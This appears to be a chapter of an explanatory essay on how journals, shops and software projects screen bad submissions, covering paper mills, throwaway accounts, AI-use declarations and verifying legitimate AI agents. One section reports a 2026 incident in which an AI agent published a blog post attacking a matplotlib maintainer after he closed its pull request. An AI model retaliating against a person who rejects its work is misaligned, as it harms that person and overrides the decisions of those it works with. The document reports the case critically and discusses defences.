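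Editors can reasonably explain checks that people can pass only by doing better work, while keeping exact scores and thresholds private. If an editor tells an author that a manuscript scored 0.71 against a limit of 0.67, the author can reword it until it scores 0.66. If the editor says that reference 14 doesn't seem to exist, the author can produce the source or admit the mistake. A careless author might just delete the reference, so the editor should also ask the author to verify the rest of the list.

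Customers and authors whom the screen wrongly refuses also need to know what to do next. A shop can suggest another way to pay or give the customer a number to call. A journal can tell the author what evidence would reverse the decision without revealing how it scored the manuscript.

### Paper mills and throwaway accounts

Paper mills have adapted to journals' checks for years. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports that journals have published more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years. Many mills probably relied on templates, changing only the technical terms between papers. Software could look for the repeated sentences, but a language model can now write each paper differently. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, mills used to hire people with doctorates to prepare papers and now also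 use AI to write them. They can also use AI to generate realistic data, which makes data files easier to fake.

Mills can afford to spend a lot on getting past a check. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts their fees at $1,000 to $25,000 and describes bribes to editors. A check that costs $200 to pass won't deter a mill that earns $5,000 from a paper, but it might deter a student with a genuine one. The school's correction fails in this case because the bad submitters are willing to pay more than the good ones.

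Mills can't change how they make money as easily. They sell places on author lists to strangers, so their papers often have authors who have never worked together. To avoid this pattern, a mill would have to sell to groups that had already worked together, which would limit its sales. *Confronting the inevitable* (Singer, 2025) similarly recommends using software to look for implausible connections between authors and editors. An odd group of authors is a good reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof, since genuine collaborations also bring strangers together.

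Publishers' joint efforts now intercept about 1,000 paper mill submissions a month, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026). The 400,000 suspected papers average about 1,700 a month over 20 years, and the recent rate is probably higher. So the publishers are catching a meaningful number, but many papers may still get through. A mill can also send a rejected paper to another journal, so the 1,000 interceptions could include the same paper more than once.

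Submitters can also adapt easily by opening throwaway accounts. Stripe links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people who open several accounts, for example to reuse free trials. It recognizes many of these people from its records of earlier abuse at other businesses. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, blocked 2,000 users a day from abusing its free service this way. A single journal has no comparable records of abuse elsewhere.

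### The AI agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked a software maintainer in a blog post after he rejected its code (Willison, 2026). The agent, using an account called crabby-rathbun, had sent a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

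Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says he spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted someone to learn from it. An AI agent could write the code, but the project would gain no new contributor. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging anyway.

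The agent's owner came forward anonymously, according to the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints a later post by Shambaugh. The owner called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually told it to reply on its own. The owner denied ordering or reading the attack but left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

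A card thief rarely complains in public when a bank refuses a payment, but an AI agent can write a public attack on a maintainer in minutes. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent that attacked him, usually when people had read its post instead of his, and he had no way to find out who owned it. Maintainers can reduce the personal risk by publishing their rules in advance, citing the relevant rule when they refuse a request, and closing it from a shared project account. These steps wouldn't stop an attack, but they would make it harder to present the decision as one person's prejudice.

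### When submitters believe in their work

A card thief knows that the card isn't hers, and the cardholder can usually confirm it, but people who submit weak AI-assisted work often don't mean to deceive anyone. Some believe that a chatbot has helped them find a serious bug or write a good paper. The owner of the matplotlib agent was careless but seems to have wanted it to help scientific software. Others respond to pressure at work. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes paper mills' customers as scientists who need publications for their careers.

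Blocking a sincere author's paper doesn't teach her how to write a better one. Guidance can, if following it is easier than cheating. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve their work or manipulate how it looks. In that model, when improving takes too much effort, everyone who tries to get a better result chooses manipulation. A tool that checks authors' references and lists the ones it can't find may therefore help more than a page that tells authors to check them.

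Editors have little reason to expect a written policy alone to have much effect on authors' use of AI. Wang and colleagues report that AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. The comparison can't show what would have happened without the policies, and more AI writing doesn't necessarily mean worse papers.

Suppose the invented journal receives 300 bad manuscripts a month, half from sincere authors, a third from people under career pressure, and the rest from paper mills. A tool that checks manuscripts before submission might prevent 40% of the first group's bad manuscripts, 10% of the second's and none of the mills'. The monthly total would fall to 230.

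The journal could test the tool by showing it to a random half of authors for a month. With these proportions, it would receive about 115 bad manuscripts from authors who saw the tool and 150 from the others, a gap that would seldom occur by chance. The tool should report only faults that anyone can verify, not the journal's risk score.

Universities and funders can influence career pressure more than journals can. They could judge applicants on their five best papers instead of how many they have published, which would make a weak sixth paper less valuable. Guidance probably won't persuade someone who is ready to pay a mill thousands of dollars, so journals will still need to block some submissions.

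### Letting legitimate AI agents in

Card companies also have to let through some of the automated buyers that their systems learned to block. A customer may now ask an AI agent to find the €80 shoes and pay for them, and the agent can look much like a criminal's script to the shop. Stripe scores payments made through its checkout page by how likely they are to come from a malicious bot. A shop can use the score to stop software from buying up limited-edition shoes while still accepting some automated purchases.

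Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes in 2025 to identify legitimate agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, so the shop can verify where they came from. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens to use instead of the customer's card number. These schemes depend on shops taking part, and few merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey were ready to accept payments from AI assistants.

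Some academic conferences now admit declared AI work in a similar way. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, allowed authors to use AI in 2026 as long as humans took responsibility for the work, according to Wang and colleagues. COLM, a conference on language models, requires authors to disclose substantial help from AI. Like an identity check, a declaration doesn't show that a paper is good.

Declarations work only if honesty doesn't put authors at a serious disadvantage. Suppose declaring AI use lowers a manuscript's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, and the journal catches one in twenty authors who hide it. Authors then do better by hiding it unless the penalty for getting caught is worse than losing two acceptances, because a 5% chance of losing two is as bad on average as a 10% chance of losing one. At curl, submitters soon stopped answering the question about AI honestly.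 A journal will probably get more truthful answers if it applies the same standards to declared and undeclared work and punishes only false declarations.

The person who takes responsibility also has to be reachable. Naming someone on a form isn't much use if that person lets the agent answer every question, as the matplotlib agent's owner did. An intake point can require a verified person for each agent and count everything that person's agents submit toward the person's own limit and record.
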